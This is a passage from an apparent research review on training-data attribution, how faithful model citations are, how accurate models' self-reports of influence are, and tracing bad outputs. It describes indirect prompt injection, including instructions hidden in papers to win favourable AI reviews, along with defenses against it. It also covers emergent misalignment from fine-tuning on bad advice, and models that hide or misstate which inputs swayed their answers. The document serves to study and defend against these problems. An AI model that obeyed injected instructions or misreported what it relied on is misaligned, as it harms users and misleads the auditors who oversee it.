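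Most of the remaining error came from treating curved effects as straight lines, and a little came from numerical noise in the hardware. The error from straight-line estimates grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training. At the highest learning rate for the Llama model, even the corrected method reached only 0.28. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining, and its estimates correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the size of the actual errors. The formula could help an auditor decide which scores to distrust.

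### Random training

Changing only the random seed greatly changed the values Wang and Jia computed for training data, so even a perfect prediction of the average effect can disagree with the result from a single retrained model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore argue that leave-one-out tests are noisy rather than invalid. They found that common attribution methods approximated the distribution of retrained models well, but checking this takes many training runs.

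Researchers can reduce the noise by removing larger groups of training examples, averaging over seeds, or fixing the seed as MAGIC does. Fixing the seed makes the test precise, but the result then applies only to that seed. Claims about a dataset's general effect therefore need several seeds, even when the single-run correlation is 0.99.

### Redundant examples

Better derivatives and more seeds don't solve the problem of documents A and B. Suppose a fact appears in ten copies of a text, and each copy halves the model's loss on a question about it. The loss is 1 with no copies and 0.001 with all ten, where the slope is so shallow that each copy has a β of only −0.0007. The formula predicts that removing all ten would raise the loss by 0.007, but the loss would actually rise by 0.999.

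The usual retraining test wouldn't reveal this mistake. If each trial removes a random 1% of a large dataset, the chance that a trial removes all ten copies is about one in 10²⁰. A method can therefore score close to 1 on such a test and still mispredict the effect of removing a whole source, which a copyright holder or safety auditor may want to know.

In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models, individual scores predicted little of a group's effect. Worked examples had an average score near zero because helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancelled out. Yet when the researchers removed all the worked examples from a later part of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. Repetition may not be the only reason, since the worked examples used the same format as the test, and removing them for eight passes through the data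 is far more than a small change in weight.

As with duplicates in a prompt, the remedy is to remove the whole group. Continuing training from a saved checkpoint without the group takes much less computation than starting again, but it doesn't measure the effect of what the model had already learned from the group by that checkpoint.

### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often rank the same data very differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The methods measured influence using gradients, the model's internal states, the similarity of text embeddings from other models, or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately within some of these types of method and very little between types. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings were almost uncorrelated.

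Two rankings can differ overall and still agree about many pairs of documents, so Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. For methods from different families, it exceeded 65% only when a word-based method was paired with an embedding-based one.

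Some of the disagreement comes from what each method treats as similar. Keyword methods often matched documents because they contained the same prompt template. Gradient-based methods sometimes grouped a refusal to answer a dangerous question with a statement of the model's knowledge cutoff, although their topics are unrelated. Schoenegger and Roth suggest combining methods for a fuller picture. That may help with exploration, but averaging scores that measure different things doesn't estimate how removing training data would change the model.

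Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a desired claim. A company in a dispute with a publisher could try all 12 methods and report only the one that ranks the publisher's articles lowest. The publisher could report only the one that ranks them highest, and each side could accurately describe its method as published and widely used.

The parties could make it harder to pick a method for the answer it gives by agreeing on the method, the outcome to be measured and the groups of documents before anyone sees the scores. They could also agree on a retraining test that removes all of the publisher's articles and compares the result with removing an equal amount of similar text. The test could use a smaller model if necessary. A smaller model may respond differently to the removal, but neither side could choose the test's answer in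 advance.

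## Checking a model's citations and self-reports against measured influence

Most people who use a model will never run an ablation or retrain the model. The easiest substitute is to ask the model what it relied on. If the city engineer tells it to cite its sources, the recommendation may say that cracks of this kind require closure and cite table C. That citation is more text from the same model, not a measurement of C's contribution. To find out whether it is accurate, someone still has to change or remove C and see whether the recommendation changes.

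### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also contributed to the statement. A post-rationalised citation, as in their Berlin example, is correct but unfaithful, because the model added the citation to an answer it already had.

An engineer who finds the closure rule in table C has confirmed only that the citation is correct. *Cited but Unused* points out that such checks can't detect post-rationalised citations, which pass them by definition. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) adds that a model can write identical text whether a fact came from the text it was given or from its training. The paper therefore uses activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal numbers during a run and records how the output changes. This identified components that influence citing, and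 intervening on them made the model add citations it had left out.

A tester can change the documents and run the model again without access to its internals. *Cited but Unused* does this by editing a value. Suppose the model states that the limit for cracks is 4 millimetres and cites table C. The tester changes 4 to 6 everywhere in the documents, including their titles, and asks again. If the model answers 6, it used the documents, and if it still answers 4, it relied on memory. The tester discards cases where the model gives both values or neither. The method can't handle values that appear in the question.

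Replacing a source with opposing text doesn't measure the same thing as deleting it. The answer "6" shows that the table can override the model's memory, but it doesn't show that the model needed the table when the two agreed.

### Moving a citation with a few words

To test citations, Wallat and colleagues (2024) had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to cite its sources, answer questions from retrieved passages. They then copied a few words from a cited statement into another passage and ran the model again. When the statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

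In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on smaller models and added a control without planted text. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. When the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

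The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for another statement. Without planting, the model cited these passages every time, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected them on that basis. The model still cited them somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time after planting, so this high rate doesn't show that the planted words attracted citations. For relevant passages that the model had not cited for the statement, the control rate is zero, so the whole effect comes from the planted words. The citation moved to these passages in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web text.

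Khan and Bhuyan describe this as about one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, but the test doesn't quite show that. The model may well have taken its original answer from the Ledger article, in which case the first citation was faithful and only the second was wrong. Conversely, a model that answers from memory might keep citing the same article whatever anyone plants elsewhere. The test does show that matching words can determine which passage a model cites. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that some cases can be read differently, because the prompt instructed the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words.

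They also compared the model with three search agents that other developers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. This training did not detectably improve the agents' citations. On Natural Questions, the rate at which citations followed the planted text was 1.2 percentage points lower for the agent Search-R1 than for the original model (95% interval for the difference, −6.9 to 4.2). Only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant, and in that one the agent (R-Search, on the web dataset) was 3.0 points worse than the original model.

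The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages, whereas the agents had learned to search for their own. Still, the result is unsurprising, because an agent that gave the right answer with the wrong citation lost no reward. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words.

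### Removing the evidence round by round

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's verdict on a claim depends on the evidence it cites. The researchers gave models a claim and a set of sentences. The model had to label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cite the sentences behind its verdict. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, continuing for four rounds. The full text supported or refuted every claim, so a model that relied on its evidence should have switched to "not enough information" once that evidence was gone.

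If a(r) is the share of verdicts that match the original correct label after r rounds of deletion, their three measures are

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a(1) / a(0)

end-state retention = 1 − a(4) / a(0)

ideal offset = 1 − [a(1) + a(2) + a(3) + a(4)] / 4

Higher scores are better on all three, so a high "end-state retention" confusingly means that the model retained little. The table converts the first two into the share of initial accuracy that remained on FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia:

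| Model | Initial accuracy | Share left after one round | Share left after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with deletions | 96% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |

Verdicts that survive the first round are weak evidence of memory, because the remaining sentences may repeat the deleted fact. Repetition is a harder explanation to support for verdicts that survive four rounds, though a model could still be using a sentence it never cites. Differences between datasets also suggest memory. Llama kept 32% of its accuracy on FEVER and 27% on a set of climate claims, both checked against Wikipedia, but only 7% on each of two sets checked against scientific or medical sources, which it had probably memorised less thoroughly.

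Ordinary fine-tuning produced the most accurate model in the table, but also the one that depended least on its evidence. The training examples always included the evidence, so the model never had to learn when to withhold a verdict. Deng and colleagues' method, REAL, pairs each example with a copy that lacks the evidence and has "not enough information" as the correct answer. Annotators often miss other sentences that would also settle a claim, so three other models first search for these, and REAL deletes any that at least two of them identify.

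The trained model's accuracy also fell sharply on the other three datasets, by 92–96% after one round of deletions. But its accuracy on the climate claims before any deletions was only 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Asking whether a suggestion changed the answer

Citations identify where a statement came from. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had models report whether their answers depended on something in the prompt. In the main experiments, a user asks a factual question and adds a tentative suggestion, which may be right or wrong. The model must end its response with a line that begins "RELIED ON:", followed by any supplied information its answer depends on, or "none".

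To check that line, they remove the suggestion and generate four new answers:

- The suggestion is influential if the original answer matches it and at most one of the four new answers does.
- It is non-influential if the original answer doesn't match it, or if at least three of the new answers do.
- They leave the case unscored if the original answer matches and exactly two of the new answers do.

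A model makes an omission when it fails to report a suggestion that influenced its answer, and a false attribution when it credits a suggestion that made no difference. In one case of omission, a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in the television series *Dallas*. The model agreed and wrote "RELIED ON: none". Without the suggestion, it correctly answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times.

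Balanced accuracy gives both errors equal weight:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model that always credits the suggestion, never does, or decides at random scores 0.50. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, and their scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Here are five of them, followed by a small open model before and after the training described below:

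| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Nine of the eleven models credited at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers, and the models rarely mentioned the influence elsewhere in their responses. A stricter instruction told three open models to name only information whose removal would change the answer. It helped one model slightly and didn't help the other two.

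### Training a model to report influence

Zhou and colleagues' training method, CREDIT, uses the reruns to correct the model's reports. The model answers a question and writes its "RELIED ON" line. Four reruns then determine whether the information was influential, and the software rewrites the line to match, without changing the reasoning or the answer. The model then trains on the corrected responses. The training data covers user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI.

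Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86 on the main test set. Before training, the model omitted every influential suggestion. Afterwards, it omitted 14% of them and falsely credited 14% of the non-influential ones. Three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the examples, the score stayed at 0.50, so the improvement came from the content of the corrections, not from practice at writing the line.

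When the researchers trained only the reasoning, the model learned to acknowledge an influential suggestion there before it wrote its answer, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74. The balanced accuracy of the line that the user reads stayed at 0.50. It also failed to improve when the researchers excluded that line from the training, so the failure was not caused by teaching the model to write "none".

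A model's reasoning and its final line can disagree even after CREDIT. For example, a question about which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated came with a tag giving the false answer "Fidel Castro". The trained model ended its reasoning by noting that it relied on the tag, but then answered "Fidel Castro" and wrote "RELIED ON: none".

The score of 0.86 makes the reports look more informative than they are. A model seldom gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion swayed it, so a user with no report could credit the suggestion whenever the answer matches it and score between 0.76 and 0.89. The harder cases are answers that agree with the suggestion, because the user can't tell whether the model would have given them anyway. On these, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77. But when asked how many houses a game of Monopoly has, the trained model answered 32 and said it would not have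 done so without the user's suggestion, although it had given 32 in all four reruns.

The skill also transfers better to some kinds of information than to others. CREDIT improved reports about two kinds that were missing from the training data (question tags and users' claims of expertise), but it barely helped with notes in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of search results, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. When two items in the prompt supported conflicting answers, CREDIT raised the three main models' scores from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79. But the two Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8–9% of the cases where that answer was the influential item.

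A more basic problem is that CREDIT's labels, like leave-one-out scores, miss the influence of documents that duplicate each other. If the engineer asks only whether the girder has a crack and supplies the inspection report and the newspaper article, both documents count as non-influential. The "correct" line is then "RELIED ON: none", which the instructions define as the model answering from its own knowledge, although it could not have known about the crack without the documents.

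Zhou and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by testing single items or items that conflict. They note that finding items that matter only jointly would require rerunning the model with combinations of items removed. Training a model on single removals, when its prompts contain many overlapping documents, could therefore teach it to deny that its sources influenced its answer.

### Reports about reasons, words and missing inputs

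A self-report may also name a reason within a document instead of the document itself. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. They then estimated the real priorities from the model's choices in 400 other problems, using the formula

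logit(p) = β(0) + Σ β(f) × d(f)

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d(f) is A's advantage on attribute f, and β(f) is the weight inferred from the choices. If safety has a weight of 1.2 and A is one level safer, safety adds 1.2 in A's favour. If efficacy has a weight of 0.9 and A is two levels better, efficacy adds 1.8, so it influences the choice more than safety does.

The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches were near ties. The named attribute differed from the inferred driver 42% of the time when the two largest effects were nearly equal, compared with 11% when they were far apart. Because the formula is only an estimate, Freedman and Toni also tested 314 mismatches by deletion. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of them, while removing the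 named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Still, the models did not name attributes arbitrarily. When one of the four was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, they named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

Models' reports about the influence of single words can be less accurate. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted one earlier word at a time from a model's reasoning and looked for deletions that changed the most probable next word. They then asked the same model whether deleting that word would make a difference. Across four models and three sets of questions, the models wrongly said no for between 10.7% and 79.7% of the words whose deletion had changed the next word. For example, deleting "and" made "significant" more probable than "complete", although the model predicted no change.

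A changed word often leaves the conclusion intact, so this is a hard test of self-knowledge. The models may also have been judging whether a word was relevant, not whether it had an effect. Human reviewers checked 150 of the words that one model had dismissed and agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning. But these words can still do harm. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the most influential prompt word that the model considered unimportant, by intervening inside the model, accuracy on mathematics problems rose by up to 8.9 percentage points.

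Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested how well models predict the effect of information they have not yet seen. They gave ten text-and-image models part of an input, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and asked what they would answer if they had the rest. When the researchers supplied the missing part, answers changed more often than the models had predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. On the film task, where the models listed genres, the median rate of change was 70.1%, while the median predicted rate was at most 9.6% on any task.

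Some of these errors are excusable because the models hadn't been shown the posters. They could still have answered that the summary wasn't enough, but they rarely did. The prompt also included a sentence saying it was normal to repeat the current answer if the missing input would add nothing. For two models, removing that sentence raised the median predicted rate of change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%, but actual changes still usually exceeded predicted ones.

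The models also misjudged inputs that they had seen. When they had both the summary and the poster, they claimed in 48.8% of cases that only the summary would have produced the same answer, but this was true in only 25.5%.

### Training a model to predict its own ablations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answer changed when they removed it. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the answer would become. The original model got both parts right 8.9% of the time, and the trained copy 83.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached only 58.1%.

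Li and colleagues take this gap as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A simpler explanation may account for some of the gap. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to predict a different model's answer. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that CREDIT relies on introspection, and they found that a classifier could partly predict influence from the question and the suggested answer alone. For an auditor, whether a model's predictions remain accurate on new kinds of input matters more than how the model makes them.

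### When a self-report can replace a rerun

When it is possible to remove a single suggestion and rerun the model, doing so is a much better way to check the suggestion's influence than relying on the model's self-report. Zhou and colleagues found that one rerun without the suggestion reproduced the labels from four reruns with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the single rerun was one of the four, but it is far higher than the accuracy of any model's self-reports.

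A self-report is most useful to people who can't remove an item from the prompt and rerun the model to measure its influence. For example, a resident who receives a model's recommendation about a bridge in a letter has only one response and no access to the prompt. Some items, such as the earlier part of a long conversation, are also hard to remove without changing the task. And a company that answers millions of questions a day may not want to pay for several reruns of each.

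In these cases, someone should first measure the model's error rates on the same kind of information. The value of a report also depends on how often that information changes answers. In the table above, the trained Qwen3-8B acknowledges a suggestion in 68% of the answers that depend on it and 10% of those that don't. If a quarter of 1,000 answers depend on the suggestion, the model acknowledges it correctly 170 times and falsely 75 times, so 69% of its acknowledgments are true. If only 5% of answers depend on it, those counts are 34 and 95, and 26% of the acknowledgments are true. A report of "none" is then wrong only about 2% of the time, mainly because influence is rare.

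A company could use such reports to decide which answers to rerun first, but it should also rerun a random sample of those marked "none" to find influences the reports omitted. When an untrained model mentions no influence, that is much weaker evidence that there was none, since most of the frontier models failed to acknowledge at least 69% of the suggestions that changed their answers. Zhou and colleagues and Li and colleagues advise checking self-reports by experiment when the stakes are high. For example, an engineer deciding whether to close a bridge should delete table C and run the model again, whether or not the model cites the table.

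## Tracing bad outputs to the text or data behind them

Suppose the model tells the engineer to keep a dangerously cracked bridge open. The engineer now wants to find whatever caused the mistake and remove it. The search has the same four steps wherever the cause lies:

1. Express the bad behaviour as a number, such as the share of runs that recommend keeping the bridge open.
2. Score each candidate cause by how much it raises that number.
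3. Read the candidates with the highest scores, because some of them may be legitimate.
4. Remove the suspects, run or train the model again, and compare the result with removing the same number of candidates at random.

Researchers have to notice a bad behaviour before they can trace it to its source. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes SURF, a tool that searches a trained model for unintended behaviours, and TURF, which matches those behaviours with the training data that produced them. For example, a model may rebut a user's statement because of some feature of the prompt, whether or not it can identify the statement as true.

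### Injected instructions in the prompt

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that a model will read while working for someone else. Attribution is well suited to this attack because a successful instruction has to change the output. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random ablations, ranked the injected instruction first more than 95% of the time in its 2024 tests.

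*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) uses the model's attention weights instead of ablation. It averages the weights of only the tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, since most tokens receive little even in a decisive passage. It also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages, because passages that support the same answer split the attention between them. On one set of questions, its precision and recall in finding malicious text were both 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. It took about 10 seconds per answer, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM.

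AttnTrace can also find instructions that authors hide in scientific papers to get favourable AI-written reviews. If the reviewing model is closed, the investigator runs an open model on the same text and assumes that both models respond to the same passages.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use leave-one-out scores to stop an attack before it does damage. Their method protects agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. Before an agent takes a risky action Y, a smaller model computes

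score(X) = [log P(Y | everything) − log P(Y | everything except X)] / number of tokens in Y

for the user's request and for each piece of outside text. If any outside text scores higher than the request, another model strips the instructions out of it. The software also blanks out the agent's later reasoning, which may repeat the attacker's instruction, and the agent then chooses its action again. On two benchmarks, this brought the success rate of attacks close to zero with little loss of speed or usefulness. Like other leave-one-out tests, it could miss an instruction planted in two places.

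A text can get a high score because it influenced the action, even if nobody planted it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The transfer depends heavily on the tool's result, as it should. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 cases like this, each with one version that put the necessary detail in the user's request and another that put it in a tool result. The user authorised the same action in both versions. Using a score like CausalArmor's, they found that the tool-result version looked more like an attack in all 24 cases, with either of the two models they used to compute the score.

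Sending the money to Mallory instead, without the user's permission, also made the action look more like an attack, but on average it moved the score less than the harmless change did. A threshold that avoided every false alarm on authorised actions missed most of the unauthorised ones.

An investigator therefore also has to check what the influential text does. *PromptLocate* (2025) splits the text into segments and uses a detector, rather than influence scores, to find the ones that contain injected instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that this method can't catch a false statement that an attacker has planted as a fact. For injected instructions in long texts, they first use influence to narrow the text to a few passages, then run a detector on those.

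*AttriGuard* (2026) reruns the agent with the outside text weakened and checks whether the agent still chooses the same action. In one test, the standard setting stopped every attack, and the agent completed 67% of its tasks while under attack. Weakening the text less raised task completion to 70% but let 12% of attacks succeed. When Ahad and colleagues tried AttriGuard on their own cases, it blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that chance could explain.

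### Bad advice in the training data

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful text can make it harmful in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad career advice may start giving dangerous answers about medicines. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether some bad examples contribute more to this effect than others.

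Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. The model then answered 44 test questions ten times each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 9 for how well they fitted human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. To compute influence scores, the researchers gave opposite signs to answers that scored above and below the average for each question, so that the influence scores reflected harmfulness and not features that all the answers shared, such as being in English.

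They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, 12 times for each choice of examples, with different seeds and data orders. The results for career advice were:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, as rated by the safety classifier WildGuard | About 45% |
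| Least harmful fifth, as rated by WildGuard | About 47% |

Removing the most influential examples reduced misalignment by only five points, probably because the remaining bad examples can have the same effect. Training on a random 5% of the data made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full set. When the 5% was chosen by influence score, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%. When the researchers trained separate models on successive tenths of the ranked data, misalignment generally rose with the scores, including in the middle of the ranking.

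Part of the difference may come from how well each example teaches the narrow task. After training on the least influential fifth of the examples, the model gave bad advice on the original subject just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

Ten other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also became misaligned. In each, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left the model less misaligned than removing the least influential fifth did, but the ranking of examples by influence varied between models. For car advice, most correlations between different models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for one model trained with different seeds. For career and education advice, some correlations between models were negative. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had less effect than using OLMo's own.

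Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why some examples had more influence than others. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, overconfidence, subtlety and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. An overseer could therefore find the worst examples in one dataset without being able to write a rule that keeps similar ones out of the next dataset.

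### Tracing to directions inside the model

An ordinary influence score is computed from particular answers, so it can reflect their incidental content. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food.

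Concept Influence instead starts from a direction in the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) that represents a trait such as "evil". It then estimates how far a training example pushes the model in that direction. For the revenge answer, it pointed to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. In retraining tests on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, it separated out the damaging examples better than ordinary influence functions did.

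Two shortcuts avoid gradients. If v is the direction, a(x, y) stands for the activations on prompt x with training answer y, and y′ is the answer the model already gives, then

Vector Filter score = v · a(x, y)

Projection Difference score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Suppose one training answer measures 3.0 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer to the same prompt measures 2.9. For another prompt, the figures are 1.5 and −0.5. The Vector Filter ranks the first training answer higher, by 3.0 to 1.5. Projection Difference ranks the second higher, by 2.0 to 0.1, because that answer differs more from what the model already does. Both shortcuts worked well when the training topic was close to the test topic, but became unreliable when the harmful data was mathematical mistakes.

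Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies a similar idea to a fault that nobody planted. The open model OLMo 2 7B was trained on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Before this stage it refused certain harmful requests, but afterwards it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers subtracted the activations for the earlier refusals from those for the later, compliant answers to get a direction for the fault. They then computed the difference in activations between the two answers in each of 378,000 training pairs and looked for pairs whose difference pointed in a similar direction.

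Removing the 30,000 closest matches and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%, more than removals based on rankings from a language-model judge or a gradient-based method. Both of those methods did better, however, in the smallest removal the researchers tried.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace misalignment back to the text that models read before fine-tuning. Using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, it finds that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening one such feature by hand made 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned.

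Among a million web documents, the ones that activated these features most were often about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. A document can evidently activate a feature without teaching a model to act on it. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers removed such documents from the original training data, which isn't public for these models.

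### When removing the data doesn't help

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven ordinary habits from a small-scale version of OLMo 3's training. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 examples with several attribution methods and removed the top 10% or 25%. Except for the habit of refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random.

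Even removing the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce the model's use of bold. All the habits except refusal also appeared, some less strongly, when the model trained only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned many of these habits earlier, as part of a general assistant persona, and that most kinds of chat training bring them out.

The methods did better in a test with a known cause. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed 6,000 examples and retrained:

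| How they chose the examples | Risky advice among those removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge's task was easy because half of the examples were harmless. In the main experiments by Paulo and colleagues, every example was bad, and harmfulness ratings hardly helped. But when they also tried a half-and-half mixture, influence scores changed misalignment at least as much as the ratings did. So the weak result for influence functions in the table may depend on how Rosser and Lee set them up.

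### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The candidate causes of a behaviour are therefore the model's own responses, called rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a test built by planting a behaviour with a known cause. A small model learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from ten examples and then from bonus rewards for some early responses that contained "QZXBT".

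Retraining in a very similar setup confirmed the cause. Removing the rewarded responses reduced the behaviour's frequency by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing random responses changed nothing.

Gradient-based methods picked out rewarded responses about four times as often as chance, but ranking by the size of the gradient alone, with no information about "QZXBT", did as well or better in two of three runs. The training algorithm learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The bonuses created such differences, so they tended to produce large updates whatever they rewarded. The methods had identified the training steps that changed the model. They could hardly have picked out individual responses within those steps, because this test gave all the responses in a step the same gradient.

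Nautiyal therefore computed a separate gradient for each response, using new responses from a saved copy of the model. Most of these contained "QZXBT" by then, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by the probability the model assigned them identified those with the word at least as well as any gradient method did. After Nautiyal corrected for this probability, the gradient's direction was informative in two of the three runs, and its size was informative in a different two. One of the positive results for direction disappeared when Nautiyal repeated the test on new responses from the same model.

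The tokens of "QZXBT" alone gave a more promising result. In all three runs, their gradient pointed in the direction of the behaviour, which supports scoring tokens rather than whole responses. The study covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and one made-up word, so the result may not hold for a diffuse trait such as flattery. Nautiyal recommends comparing any attribution method with gradient size and fluency, and repeating the test with several seeds and sets of responses.

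### Faults in the overseer

Most of these studies used a language model to judge which outputs were bad, and that judge can make mistakes. In one case, an assistant had three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, but told the user that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

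*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho, treats four factors in a judgment as players in a cooperative game. The first three are whether the judge sees the question, whether it sees the source passages, and whether it has a list of requirements that define an error. The fourth is the judge itself, which is either a language model or a program that checks each claim against evidence with a small entailment model. The researchers tested all 16 combinations on 166 answers, which let them compute exact Shapley values.

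The source passages accounted for all of the language-model judge's gain in recall (the share of errors found), raising it by 0.322. The list of requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Showing the judge the question improved neither recall nor the number of false alarms.

Kumar and colleagues chose this three-factor analysis after seeing the results. Their original prediction, which covered all four factors, failed because the source received +0.105 and the type of judge +0.181. Without the source, the checking program marks every claim as unsupported. It therefore finds every error but raises 9.45 false alarms per error-free answer, and adding the source cannot increase recall. The program and the source are substitutes in this calculation, like documents A and B.

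The recall figures also depend on a small language model that decides whether a judge's complaint matches an error marked by human annotators. In a larger sample, giving the judge the source raised recall by 0.263 when this model decided the matches. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, adding the source made no clear difference, because even without the source, the judge quoted so much text that it got credit for most errors.

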